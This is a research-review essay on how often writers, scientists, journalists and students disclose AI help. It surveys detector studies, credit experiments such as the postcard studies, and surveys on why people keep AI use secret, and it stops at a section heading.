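Disclosure is rare in doctoral dissertations, as it is in journal articles, but dissertations are subject to fewer rules about AI. Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026), in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, collected a near-complete set of American dissertations in science, technology, engineering and mathematics from 2019 to May 2026, about 226,000 in all. They ran Pangram on the abstracts, checked on a sample that the abstracts represented the full texts well, and searched nearly all the full texts for acknowledgements of AI. They found AI writing in none of the dissertations from before 2023 and in 29% of those from 2026. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclosed any AI use, and the researchers could identify few universities with an AI policy that explicitly covered dissertations.

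At most about one in six of the 29% of students with AI writing disclosed it, even if every student who disclosed AI use was in that group. The real share is probably lower, since some students will have acknowledged help that a detector doesn't pick up, such as with programming. At the AACR, which required disclosure, the upper limit was one in four. The two groups differ in too many ways for this comparison to measure the effect of a rule, but it suggests that the PhD students' low rate of disclosure is not unusual.

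Most newspapers have no published policy on AI, though their readers want to know about its use. Russell and colleagues collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged 9.1% of them, of which 57% appeared to be AI-generated and 43% a mix of human and AI writing. The flagged share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Some of the researchers work for Pangram Labs, which sells the detector. As a check, the team ran a rival detector, GPTZero, on 1,000 of the articles. The two agreed on 98% of the articles that Pangram classified as human, but on only 78% of those it classified as AI-generated.

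The researchers then read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that seven (3.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 7%) mentioned AI. They also looked for an AI policy on each paper's website. They found none at 186 papers, while 12 allowed AI and two banned it. Their often-repeated finding that 94% of publishers did not disclose AI use refers to these policies, not to notices on articles.

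Each newspaper counts once in the 3.5%, so the figure describes the typical newspaper rather than the typical article. Advance Publications, which owns several large regional news sites, used AI for 81% of its weather reports and discloses it on that kind of story. Readers of a chain like that would see far more notices than the 3.5% suggests. Because of GPTZero's disagreements, some of the 193 articles without a notice may also have had no AI in them. But even if a fifth of the 200 articles were human work and all seven notices were genuine, the rate would rise only to 4.4%.

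Trivial help probably doesn't explain all of this nondisclosure. The team fact-checked 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 41 of the AI group and 5 of the human group. The errors included invented quotations and wrong statistics, which readers might have watched for if the articles had disclosed AI use.

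Russell and colleagues also studied 44,803 opinion pieces from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*. The share flagged for AI use rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. In the summer of 2025 it was 4.6%, more than six times the rate for news stories in the same papers. Most of the flagged writers were guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists. Regular columnists were almost never flagged. The researchers describe this AI use as almost completely undisclosed, but they don't give a count for these pieces as they do for the news articles.

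Two cases from August 2026 show what kind of AI help can lead to such a flag. In *No One Has Run the AI Studies*, Saunders (2026) describes a Harvard economist who used AI to shorten an essay for the *Financial Times*. Pangram scored it above 70%. The newspaper bans AI from the writing process, which the economist said he hadn't known, and it later added a note to the piece. A Berkeley mathematician used AI to edit an opinion piece for *The San Francisco Standard*, which allows this, and her score was 33%. Both publicly acknowledged using AI after others raised it, so these were cases of passive non-disclosure, not active concealment. They also show that a high score doesn't mean a chatbot supplied the argument.

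For some kinds of writing, there are figures on AI use but not on disclosure. In *Nearly 50% of press releases are now AI-written*, a piece for Pangram Labs, Aerts (2026) reports that 48% of the press releases on PR Newswire, the largest American distributor, contained AI text in June 2026, roughly twice the share a year before. Holloway, writing for an association of independent authors, reports on a 2025 survey of more than 1,200 authors by BookBub, a company that promotes books to readers. Of those authors, 69% of whom only self-published, 45% used generative AI and 48% planned never to.

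Nobody seems to have compared detected AI use with disclosures in personal blogs, newsletters or self-published books, as Russell and colleagues did for newspapers. This makes the library post's setting, where no editor or publisher is involved, one of the least measured. Bloggers might disclose more because they answer to nobody, or less because nobody reminds them.

### What writers report about themselves

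All the disclosure rates so far are based on actual disclosures, such as a notice in an article or a "yes" on a submission form. The accompanying estimates of AI use come from software. Surveys rely instead on what people remember and will admit, and someone who hides AI use from readers may also hide it from a researcher.

In a 2025 survey of 1,190 writing professionals commissioned by Gotham Ghostwriters, Bernoff reports that 61% used AI at least sometimes and 26% used it daily. Among those who used it at least sometimes, 63% had it generate text that they then edited, and 7% published its text without significant editing. Publishers Weekly (2025) gives the 7% as a share of all respondents, but it applies only to these AI users. Of all respondents, about 38% edited AI drafts and about 4% published them without significant editing.

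The report doesn't give a figure for how many of these writers told their readers or clients. Of the most advanced users, 90% sometimes had AI generate text for them to edit, and only 25% agreed that content made with AI's help should always carry a label. At least 65% therefore both drafted with AI and didn't agree that such text always needs a label. Regular disclosure is therefore unlikely in this group, but these figures don't show how often they actually disclose. Gotham Ghostwriters and Bernoff have since run the survey again, and the results are due early next year, according to the form for Gotham Ghostwriters' *AI and the Writing Profession Survey 2026* (2026).

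Some authors deliberately hide their use of AI. Avi Staiman, who runs a company that edits academic papers, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen that his firm is seeing a surge in requests to "de-AI" texts because authors fear that a detector or an editor will catch them. He gives no numbers, and clients who seek out such a service are not typical authors.

There is little evidence from other workplaces. Bloomberg Law surveyed 760 lawyers in law firms and corporate legal departments, and four in ten of those at law firms said their firm did not disclose lawyers' AI use on client bills. That is a firm's billing practice, which individual lawyers may have no say in, and it covers research and document review as well as writing. The Use.AI poll doesn't show how often people disclose, because respondents said whether they would reveal AI's part in their work, not whether they had done so.

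## Do writers credit AI less than a human helper?

Writers probably credit AI less than a human helper, but the difference looks smaller than several papers on disclosure suggest. In what seems to be the only experiment to compare the two directly, 74% of participants named an AI as an author of a text it had written for them, and 82% named a person they believed had written one. In a separate survey, employees thought an AI deserved somewhat less credit than a colleague for the same work. None of these people had much to lose by their answers. The result also depends on which human helpers researchers compare AI with, because writers routinely credit some and hardly ever credit others.

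### How people credit one another

Scientific publishing has the most explicit rules. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) reserves authorship for people who contributed substantially to planning the work or analysing its data, drafted or critically revised the text, approved the final version and accept responsibility for it. Some journals also list who did what, and by 2019 more than 120 were using a standard set of roles called CRediT, according to He and colleagues.

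Helpers who don't qualify as authors can still be credited. Authors often thank their editors in the acknowledgements. Gøtzsche, Kassirer and colleagues (2009) explain in *What Should Be Done To Tackle Ghostwriting in the Medical Literature?* that many journals let professional medical writers work on a paper without being listed as authors, as long as their role is acknowledged.

In less formal settings, people credit each other mostly as a courtesy to someone who would notice if the credit were missing. Fang and Lee describe research on Scratch, a website where people build on one another's programs. When someone reused a program and thanked its creator by hand, the creator felt recognised in a way they didn't with the site's automatic credit line.

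In some kinds of writing, human helpers customarily go uncredited. Politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote, and public figures publish ghostwritten memoirs under their own names. Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) write in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that this usually happens because the named author lacks the time, background knowledge or writing skill, or because a famous name sells the book.

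In medicine, ghostwriting is considered bad practice, and some people call it scientific misconduct. In the worst cases, drug companies have hired writers to produce papers that promote their products, then named academic doctors as the authors. Yet Lacasse and Leo (2010), in *Ghostwriting at Elite Academic Medical Centers in the United States*, found that only 10 of the 50 centres they studied explicitly prohibited it.

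Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues (2011), in *Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals*, surveyed corresponding authors for 896 articles that six leading medical journals published in 2008, and 630 replied. Of the 622 articles with usable answers, 49 (7.9%) had a ghost author, someone who had earned authorship but wasn't named, compared with 11.5% in 1996. Honorary authors, who were named without having done enough to earn it, were more common, appearing on 17.6% of the articles. Times Higher Education's *Research Intelligence* reports that the researchers thought the true rates were probably higher, since some authors may have been reluctant to admit to dubious practices and all six journals had strict criteria.

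*And the credit goes to …* found a similar pattern in the social sciences. Of 1,878 papers, 64 (3.4%) had at least one ghost author by the ICMJE's criteria, while about 43% had at least one honorary author. Over-crediting seems to be common in biomedicine too. Retraction Watch's *Gift authorship common in psychology, survey suggests* (2024) cites a survey in which 75% of biomedical researchers had worked on a paper that listed an undeserving author.

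A study that didn't rely on authors' own accounts found a much higher rate of ghost authorship. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* compared the original plans for drug companies' trials with the resulting articles, looking for contributors who had been left out. *Ghostwriters in the scientific world*, a review of this research, puts the study's result at around 75%. The review also cites six surveys whose estimates of ghostwriting ranged from 0.9% to 24.1%. One would most expect to find ghost authors in industry trials, so the 75% figure doesn't describe science in general.

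The wording of the question also changes the answer. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* pooled the results of 19 surveys. When surveys mentioned no authorship criteria, 26% of researchers thought a recent paper of theirs had an honorary author. When surveys referred them to the ICMJE criteria, 18% did. When researchers instead listed what each co-author had done, and the survey teams applied the criteria themselves, the figure was 51%.

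These rates and the disclosure rates for AI measure different things. The 7.9% is a share of all articles, including those whose authors named everyone who deserved it. In a made-up example of 100 articles with five deserving contributors each, eight ghost authors would mean that only 8 of 500 contributors, or 1.6%, were left out. By contrast, at the cancer journals that ran a detector on submissions, at least three-quarters of the authors who used AI didn't declare it.

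That contrast is unfair to the authors who used AI, though. Much of the AI's help was probably editing or translation, which wouldn't earn a person authorship either. A fair comparison would look at the same help from an AI and from a person, but nobody seems to have counted how often scientists fail to acknowledge a human editor.

### The postcard experiments

Draxler and colleagues came closest to testing this in two online studies in 2022. They used GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had released in 2020, so the results show how people treated the technology when it was still unfamiliar. The first study ran in July, before ChatGPT's release, and the second in December, within weeks of it.

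In July, 30 native English speakers each produced four postcards to a friend, as if they were visiting New York. They then uploaded the cards to a website that looked like a blog, filling in a title, a date and an author. The author field was an empty box in which they could type anything. Each participant used all four of these methods:

| How the participant produced the postcard | Participants who named the AI as an author |
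|---|---|
| Wrote it without AI | 0 of 30 |
| Changed up to 30 words of an AI draft | 7 of 30 |
| Chose one of three AI postcards | 6 of 30 |
| Took a single AI postcard as it was | 7 of 30 |

When people couldn't change the card, six of the seven who named the AI listed it as the only author. When they had edited the card, all seven who named the AI listed it alongside themselves or a general label such as "Human".

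Participants also rated who each text should belong to on a scale from −50 ("me") to +50 ("AI"). They placed all three kinds of AI postcard significantly closer to the AI's end than the cards they had written themselves. Being able to edit the text made people feel more in control but didn't significantly change whose text they thought it was. In most cases, participants judged that a card belonged to the AI and then put only their own name on it. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect.

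The researchers expected people to treat an AI trained on their own writing much like a standard one. Half of the participants used a version of GPT-3 adjusted to samples of their writing and half used the ordinary model, though all were told that theirs was personalised. The study found no detectable difference in felt ownership between the groups, but with only 15 people in each, it could have detected only a large one.

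Two days later, 13 participants (43%) said it should be mandatory to mark texts written with AI's help, mostly for reasons of ethics and transparency, and 17 (57%) said it should not. No more than seven people had named the AI on any one kind of card, so for each kind, at least six of those 13 had left it off their own card. One reason people gave for opposing mandatory marking was that readers might be offended that the sender "couldn't be bothered" to write.

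The July study doesn't show whether people credit AI less than they credit a person, because nobody had a human helper. It also measured credit strictly, since its form had a field for authors but none for acknowledgements. Someone who considered the AI a helper but not an author had no obvious place to say so. In its publishing guidelines for GPT-3, OpenAI told customers to publish the text under their own name or their company's and to state that AI had generated it. By that standard, people who typed only their names had filled in the author field correctly but still needed to tell readers about the AI.

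In December, the researchers added a human helper. Each of 96 new participants received two finished postcards, one supposedly written by an AI ghostwriter and one by a person called Sasha. Sasha didn't exist and GPT-3 had written every card, so any difference in credit had to come from what people believed about the helper and not from the quality of the text. This time, participants chose the author or authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Human", "Sasha", their own name and a box for anything else.

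| | AI ghostwriter | Human ghostwriter |
|---|---|---|
| Named the ghostwriter as an author | 71 of 96 (74%) | 79 of 96 (82%) |
| Thought it should be mandatory to mark such texts | 59 of 96 (61%) | 63 of 96 (66%) |

Some participants would credit a human ghostwriter for reasons that don't apply to software. One wrote "we don't want to hurt their feelings, right?", and others mentioned intellectual property. Some who wouldn't credit a human ghostwriter cited the custom of leaving them unnamed, comparing Sasha to a personal assistant who wouldn't sign a letter. Yet most participants named Sasha, even though speechwriters and memoir ghostwriters usually aren't credited publicly. Sasha had no contract or fee that made staying unnamed part of the job, so participants may have seen Sasha more as a helpful acquaintance.

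Participants felt more ownership of the AI's postcard than of Sasha's. The difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). It may help explain why slightly fewer people named the AI, but feelings of ownership only weakly predicted whom people named in the author field. The correlation between feeling that the text belonged to the AI and naming the AI was 0.24, and the equivalent for Sasha was 0.26. Because naming someone is a yes-or-no choice, the correlation for the AI could have reached only about 0.76 even if ownership had fully determined that choice, but 0.24 is still weak compared with that maximum.

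### How big is the difference?

Fang and Lee write that studies show writers are "far less likely" to disclose or credit AI than a human collaborator, and Draxler and colleagues call the gap in their December study large. That gap was eight people, with 71 of 96 naming the AI and 79 of 96 naming Sasha. The odds of naming the AI were 2.8 and the odds of naming Sasha were 4.6, which gives an odds ratio of 0.61.

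The published test greatly overstates the evidence for this gap. Draxler and colleagues report a McNemar's test value of 31.92, which would mean that chance alone almost never produces a difference this large, but their counts can't produce a value above 8.

McNemar's test is designed for cases where each person answers twice, as here. It ignores everyone who named both ghostwriters and everyone who named neither, because they treated the AI and Sasha alike. It uses only the people who named one and not the other. Call the number who named only the AI *b*, and the number who named only Sasha *c*. The test value is

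(*c* − *b*)² / (*c* + *b*)

Eight more people named Sasha than named the AI, so *c* is *b* + 8 and the fraction is 64/(2*b* + 8). If nobody named only the AI, *b* is 0 and the fraction is 64/8 = 8. Only 17 people left Sasha out, so *b* can't be more than 17, and at that limit the fraction is 64/42, or about 1.5. The true value must lie between about 1.5 and 8.

The reported figure seems to come from putting the wrong numbers into the formula. If *b* is 71, the number of people who named the AI, and *c* is 17, the number who didn't name Sasha, then applying a common correction that subtracts 1 from the difference gives (71 − 17 − 1)² / (71 + 17), which matches the published 31.92. But *b* and *c* should count separate groups of people with opposite preferences, and anyone who named the AI but not Sasha is in both of these totals.

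Whether the gap is statistically significant depends on how many participants named the AI but not Sasha, which the paper doesn't report. With the correction, the result passes the usual threshold of 3.84 only if no more than two participants did so, or no more than four without the correction. If people had made the two choices independently, about 13 would have named only the AI. They were probably more consistent than that, so the gap may or may not be significant. The data suggest a true gap of roughly 3 to 14 percentage points in the best case, and anywhere from 5 points in the AI's favour to 21 in Sasha's in the worst.

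The gap may also have been widened a little because the researchers counted "Human" for Sasha's postcard as naming Sasha, although some participants may have meant themselves. But each participant saw both ghostwriters in turn, and those who noticed the comparison may have tried to treat them equally, which would have narrowed the gap.

The rate at which people named the ghostwriter differed much more between the two studies than between the two ghostwriters. When people received an AI postcard that they couldn't change, 7 of 30 (23%) named the AI in the empty box, and 71 of 96 (74%) named it when choosing from the menu, an odds ratio of about 9. Draxler and colleagues suggest that the menu showed people they could name the AI. That probably explains much of the difference, but the studies also had different participants and took place five months apart, and in December participants were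 told that the AI was a ghostwriter.

Support for compulsory marking rose much less, from 43% in July to 61% in December. Fewer people named the AI than supported compulsory marking when they had the empty box, but more did when they had the menu. At least 12 people with the menu therefore named the AI although they thought nobody should have to.

Later papers have also changed what the AI ghostwriter effect means. Draxler and colleagues defined it as a mismatch between ownership and authorship, in which people publish text under their own names without feeling that it is theirs. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* uses the term to mean that creators are "less likely" to acknowledge AI than a human collaborator. The mismatch can exist without writers crediting AI less than a human. In their abstract, Draxler and colleagues describe the mismatch as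 larger for human ghostwriters, because people felt less ownership of Sasha's text.

The second study that Fang and Lee cite for "far less likely" is about group brainstorming with a language model. According to He and colleagues, some of whom also ran that study, participants mostly felt that the human and the AI shared ownership. This finding is about whose work it was, and only indirectly about whether anyone would name the AI on a published text.

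### How much credit people think AI deserves

He and colleagues provide stronger evidence that people value an AI's help less than a person's, although they asked for opinions and didn't observe what anyone published. Their 155 participants, who worked at IBM like the researchers, rated 17 kinds of help from an imagined AI or colleague. On the scale from −3 to +3, 0 meant equal authorship, −1 meant secondary authorship and −2 meant a mention in the acknowledgements.

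The AI received a lower average score than the colleague in 15 of the 17 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. This selection includes both kinds of result:

| What the partner did | AI | Colleague | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Checked facts | −1.95 | −1.72 | No |
| Made recommendations without being asked | −1.37 | −1.61 | No |
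| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
| Wrote about as much as the participant | −0.67 | −0.16 | Yes |
| Turned the participant's notes into cohesive text | −0.04 | 0.17 | No |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 | Yes |
| Wrote the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 | No |

If AI and human help were valued equally, about one of the 17 tests would be significant by chance, but eleven were. Eight would still be significant under a strict correction that divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests.

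The significant gaps range from 0.31 to 0.65 of a point, all smaller than the step from an acknowledgement to secondary authorship. A half-point gap would appear if half of the participants put the AI one step below the colleague and the other half treated them alike. Small differences need some caution because wording alone can apparently move a score by about 0.2. The survey used two slightly different wordings to ask about a partner who wrote the full text on request, and the AI averaged 2.05 with one and 1.85 with the other.

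The library post shows how much credit depends on how the help is described. The blogger's chatbot turned her notes into prose and wrote most of the sentences. If an employee in the survey saw this as turning notes into cohesive text, the AI would score about −0.04, roughly equal authorship, and a colleague would score barely higher. The AI would score 0.59 and a colleague 1.19 if the employee saw it as writing most of the text.

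The AI scored higher than the colleague in only two cases, both where the helper acted without being asked, and neither difference was significant. But the AI did get significantly more credit for writing a complete text on its own initiative than for doing so on request. He and colleagues suggest that participants saw a request to an AI as part of the human's work, because the human chooses the goal and writes the prompt. One participant reported giving the human slightly more weight for this reason. Who took the initiative also mattered more to participants in the AI group, who rated its importance at 3.95 on a five-point scale, against 3.46 in the colleague group.

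Participants with a human partner cared more about how much the partner had written than those with an AI partner did (4.24 against 3.87). Writing a page takes a colleague time and effort, and some participants mentioned effort when explaining how they credited people, but nobody mentioned the AI's effort. Others said that a person has to answer for the finished document. One pointed out that readers sometimes contact an author with questions, and asked how they would contact an AI. Another thought attribution was for settling who gets paid. Some wanted to treat the AI fairly, and one deliberately gave it the credit a person would have deserved.

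Participants gave AI less credit than a human colleague, but on average they still thought it deserved at least an acknowledgement for every kind of help except correcting spelling and grammar. For that help, the AI's average score fell below −2.5, which He and colleagues treat as no credit. If participants acted on these opinions, they would mention AI's help nearly every time. Opinions about credit therefore can't account for the low disclosure rates at journals and newspapers, unless nearly all of the undisclosed help there was proofreading.

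The participants were also an unusual group. The researchers excluded anyone with no experience of generative AI, and almost a third of the rest developed, designed or studied it as part of their jobs. People who build AI systems may be more generous to them than other writers are, or more inclined to see them as mere tools. It matters too that the human partner was a colleague. Office workers generally expect to share credit with colleagues, while a speechwriter expects none. If the survey had compared AI with a paid speechwriter, the gap might have been smaller, or the AI might have received more credit than the human.

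### Would the results be the same today?

Nobody seems to have repeated the postcard experiments with a current model, or compared AI and human helpers when the writer had something to lose. Newer papers tend to restate the earlier findings instead. *AnchoredAI* (2025), about a tool that attaches an AI's comments to passages in a draft, says that people consistently give AI less credit than human collaborators and are more willing to credit human ghostwriters, but doesn't give the size of either difference.

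A more recent experiment compared AI with ordinary software instead of a person. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 497 people imagined using either generative AI or a dashboard tool for a task at work, and the AI group said they would be less likely to tell others about it.

Some of the December participants wanted to credit the AI to show how far the technology had come. That reason has probably weakened since 2022, as using a chatbot has become ordinary. Publishers have also adopted rules against AI authors. A scientist who follows them would leave the AI out of the byline and mention it in the methods section or the acknowledgements, so a study that looked only at the author field would wrongly count this as non-disclosure.

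Real stakes could also change the results. Draxler and colleagues assume that people were more willing to name the AI because nobody was going to send the postcards to a friend. If so, 74% is probably higher than the rate for real messages. But stakes can also make people hide human help. A student who pays someone to write an essay has as much reason to hide it as one who uses a chatbot, and perhaps more, since the payment shows that the cheating was planned. Naming rates might fall for both kinds of helper, and it isn't clear which would fall further.

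A better test would give writers help they believed came from an AI or from a person, let them publish to readers whose opinion mattered to them, and offer separate places to list authors and acknowledge help. A suitable form already exists. According to The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, a team at IBM that includes Jessica He has built a tool called the AI Attribution Toolkit. Its design follows the way scientific papers list who contributed what. Writers record how much a chatbot generated and what a person checked, and the toolkit turns their answers into a statement for readers.

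## What reasons do writers give for saying nothing?

Writers who don't disclose AI use mostly say either that they feel uneasy about having used it or that they expect people to think less of them for it. They mention unease slightly more often, but in the one experiment that measured both, expected disapproval was a much better predictor of who would hide AI use. The two reasons are hard to separate because people sometimes pick up the unease from those around them.

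### What people said about their own secrets

The most detailed evidence comes from the survey by Zhang and colleagues, in which 112 of the 180 chatbot users (62%) had kept their use secret at some point. They described 125 cases, and for each one they filled in blanks about the task, whom they wanted to hide their chatbot use from and how they felt, then explained their reasons.

In 37 of the cases, people were hiding what they had typed, such as questions about their health, rather than their use of AI. The researchers set those aside, along with 11 unclear answers, and sorted the reasons in the remaining 77 into seven categories.

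| Reason for secrecy | Cases | Whose judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Had moral doubts about using AI | 26 (34%) | Their own |
| Feared that others would judge their personality or attitudes | 15 (20%) | Other people's |
| Thought AI was not a wise choice for the task | 9 (12%) | Their own |
| Doubted their own competence | 8 (10%) | Their own |
| Feared that others would criticise their ability | 8 (10%) | Other people's |
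| Feared seeming insincere in a personal relationship | 7 (9%) | Other people's |
| Expected others to find it unethical or inappropriate | 6 (8%) | Other people's |

A case could have more than one reason, but the counts add up to only 79, so nearly every case had just one. People's own misgivings account for 43 of the 79 and fear of other people for 36.

Someone who used ChatGPT to help draft a recommendation letter for an immigration application felt like a fraud. A woman who used it for emails hid this from her boss so she wouldn't seem "too dumb to write an email myself". A man kept quiet because he expected the people he emailed to think he didn't care about their answers. The two examples given for the reason "not a wise choice" don't involve writing. They are asking a chatbot for family advice and asking it about a health problem.

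Most answers were a sentence or two long, and the researchers found that many could fit more than one category. The form may also have skewed the results towards private feelings, because it asked people directly how they felt after they had already named the person they were hiding their AI use from. Someone who has just written "my boss" may see no need to add that the boss would disapprove.

A larger limitation is that all 77 cases were secret. Moral doubts may be just as common among people who use AI openly, in which case those doubts wouldn't explain the secrecy.

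### Which tasks people would hide

Zhang and colleagues then ran an experiment with 300 chatbot users in the United States, assigning 50 at random to each of six imagined tasks. Five were tasks for which people in the survey had hidden their use of AI. The sixth, looking up general information, was the baseline, partly because nobody in the survey had mentioned hiding that use. The table shows the share who agreed, at least somewhat, that they would not mention using AI and that they would prefer to hide it even if someone asked.

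| Task | Would not mention it | Would hide it if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up general information | 40% | 16% |
| Creative writing | 66% | 52% |
| Academic writing | 70% | 50% |
| Schoolwork | 62% | 50% |
| Work tasks | 68% | 46% |
| Personal messages | 92% | 70% |
| Average of the five hidden tasks | 72% | 54% |

The 40% for looking something up probably reflects little secrecy, since hardly anyone mentions searching for a fact. The 16% who would hide it when asked are more surprising. People who feel awkward about AI in general might give that answer for any task.

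The four kinds of work in the middle of the table are too close to rank, because with 50 people per task, each percentage could easily be 13 points too high or too low. Personal messages do stand out, at least for not mentioning AI. People most wanted to keep quiet about using a chatbot for a thank-you letter, although neither the law nor most people's jobs forbid it. One participant explained that the letter would mean less if the recipient found out. Another, in the earlier survey, felt guilty because her partner believed she had written the loving words he received.

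The gap between the baseline and the other five tasks is partly a result of the design, since the researchers chose the baseline because people didn't hide using AI for it and the other five because people did. The baseline also involves no text for a reader, so the experiment can't show whether people hide using AI for every kind of writing.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tendency towards secrecy is broadly the same across different sorts of people. They measured self-esteem, confidence in one's abilities, helpfulness towards others, concern about privacy, age, gender, education and how often people used chatbots, and none of these significantly predicted secrecy.

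That goes somewhat beyond the data. The task and all the personal measures together explained only about 17% of the variation in people's willingness to stay silent, so people given the same task differed a great deal for reasons the researchers hadn't measured. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. One extra point on the four-point confidence scale could have gone with anything from nearly a full point less desire to hide AI use, on a seven-point scale, to about a quarter of a point more. More specific attitudes may be better predictors than general traits, as valuing openness about AI was in the experiment with readers and writers.

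### Fear of others, or a bad conscience?

Zhang and colleagues then tried to find out why the tasks differed. Each participant rated six statements about the task they had read. Three were about their own views: that needing AI made them feel less competent, that they doubted it was effective for the task, and that using it was unethical. The other three were about what other people would think of their abilities, their character and the ethics of using AI.

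The researchers used the answers in a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the task's effect on the wish to hide AI use passes through a judgement about using AI.

Expected judgement by others accounted for 88.8% of the difference between the hidden tasks and the baseline in active concealment of AI use, and 92.3% of the difference in merely not mentioning it. People given one of the five hidden tasks scored 2.108 points higher on expected judgement than people given the baseline, and each extra point went with 0.704 of a point more desire to hide AI use. Multiplying the two gives 1.48 points, which implies a total difference in active concealment of about 1.67 points. People's own misgivings were also higher for the hidden tasks, by 1.245 points, but they had no significant effect on either kind of secrecy once the analysis took expected judgement into account.

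Private misgivings come out slightly ahead in the survey but play almost no role in the experiment. I think most of this conflict comes from reading the 88.8% as a share of all secrecy.

It is a share of the difference in people's wish to hide AI use between looking something up and one of the other five tasks. Anything that makes a person equally secretive in every task cancels out. Suppose a vague embarrassment about AI added one point to everyone's wish to hide it in every task, including looking things up. The gap between the tasks would stay the same, so the analysis would attribute none of it to embarrassment.

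The two studies also asked different people. The people behind all 77 cases had hidden something, whereas the experiment included ordinary chatbot users, many of whom had no qualms. Of the 50 who read about schoolwork, only 10% thought using AI for it was unethical, but 70% thought other people would consider it unethical. So at least 30 expected disapproval for something they didn't consider wrong. The ethical objections of five people can't explain why 25 would hide their AI use, even if they are the deciding reason for those five.

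The analysis is weaker evidence about causes than its percentages suggest. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the tasks but not the judgements. They also asked people whether they would hide AI use before asking what others would think of it, so some participants may have reported that others would disapprove to justify an answer they had already given. The model also fitted the data poorly by one standard measure (its RMSEA was 0.126, and researchers usually want less than about 0.08). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the poor fit and call their work exploratory.

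Conscience may also give a writer reasons both to hide AI use and to disclose it. Fang and Lee distinguish a writer's view of using AI from her view of disclosing it, and suggest that someone who thinks AI use unethical may hide it, while someone who values openness may admit it. The same person will often hold both views. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, participants rated their own misgivings on three statements adapted from Zhang and colleagues. Each additional point of misgiving was associated with about 23% higher odds of calling disclosure necessary, though the result was not statistically significant. If some uneasy people disclose their AI use and others hide it, the average could show no effect.

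Psychologists make a similar distinction between guilt and shame, and *Stuck in a Spiral* (Hamilton, Nnam and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI use. Guilt is about an act ("I did something wrong") and tends to make people want to put it right, while shame is about the self ("I am wrong") and tends to make them hide. The survey's category of moral doubts mixes the two, since it includes both a person who felt he was cheating and one who felt like a fraud.

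Guilt doesn't always lead writers to disclose their AI use. Hamilton and colleagues interviewed a student who had used AI for a piece of work. She felt guilty when a classmate complained about a bad result on the same work, but she still said nothing. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites research in which students who felt more guilt about AI were less willing to report using it. They were also less willing to use it for creative tasks, so guilt may prevent some of the AI use that would otherwise need disclosing.

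### How other people's disapproval becomes shame

Hamilton and colleagues interviewed 19 computing students at four American universities between July and November 2025. They had undergraduates conduct the interviews because they thought students would be franker with their peers. Eight of the 19 would tell close friends, or people who already used AI openly, about their own use, but most hid it from classmates and teachers. They closed tabs, switched windows when a professor walked past, or dimmed their screens.

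Some felt bad even when the course allowed their use of AI. One said he felt this way when he only asked for an example problem. Several had good reason to expect disapproval, because they had seen it or joined in. One class mocked its teacher for getting ideas from AI. A student who closed ChatGPT as quickly as she could admitted that she didn't use it in front of strangers because she silently judged classmates who used it.

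The interviews show how someone might come to expect judgement without any rule or accusation. One woman felt ashamed after her sister saw her using AI and said, "Oh no, not that." The interviewees were volunteers talking mainly about computing coursework, so the interviews can't show how common such feelings are.

*Beyond the Human-AI Binaries* (2025) describes the same process in an experienced academic writer it calls Mei. She used AI for language suggestions and thought it helped her present her own voice. At a teaching workshop, her colleagues were hostile to students' use of AI in writing. She tried to conceal AI's help and began to describe her need for it as a "weakness" and a "deficiency". If she had filled in Zhang and colleagues' survey, she could have given doubt about her own competence as her reason for not disclosing, and the researchers would have counted that doubt as her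 own judgement, even though it had started with her colleagues.

### What workers and writers have said since

Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude chatbots, used one to interview 1,250 people about AI in their jobs. Of the 1,000 from the general workforce, 69% mentioned the social stigma of using AI at work. Of the 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, 70% mentioned trying to manage what their peers would think. One fact-checker kept silent after a colleague said they hated AI, and told the interviewer, "I don't tell anyone my process."

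Those percentages count people who raised the subject, whether or not they hid their AI use. Another AI tool calculated them from the transcripts. The people interviewed had all agreed to talk to a chatbot, so they were probably more at ease with AI than most people, but most of them had still noticed the stigma.

People seem much more open when surveys ask about their behaviour. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports on the software company's survey of 1,006 American office workers in April and May 2026. About three in four said they were open with their managers and colleagues about using AI.

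The two findings are compatible. A person can tell her office that she uses a chatbot and still send a client a report without mentioning that the chatbot wrote the summary. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would tell colleagues but not clients. By 2026 many managers also encouraged AI use, and their workers had less to fear from telling them.

People in that study also feared that a simple label would erase their share of the work, a worry that the seven categories don't quite capture. Some would disclose using AI if they could explain how little it had done, but not if readers would assume they had done nothing themselves. A participant in the experiment by Fang, Wen and Lee had a similar worry about fiction. This person wanted to disclose, but expected readers who dislike AI to overestimate its role even after an honest explanation.

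The blogger with the library post would have this problem, because "I used AI for this post" leaves out her notes, her cuts and the dates she checked. If she thinks readers will assume the worst, she may feel that the label would mislead them more than saying nothing. This is a better reason than embarrassment, although a fuller note would solve much of the problem.

### Extra checks, extra work and no penalty

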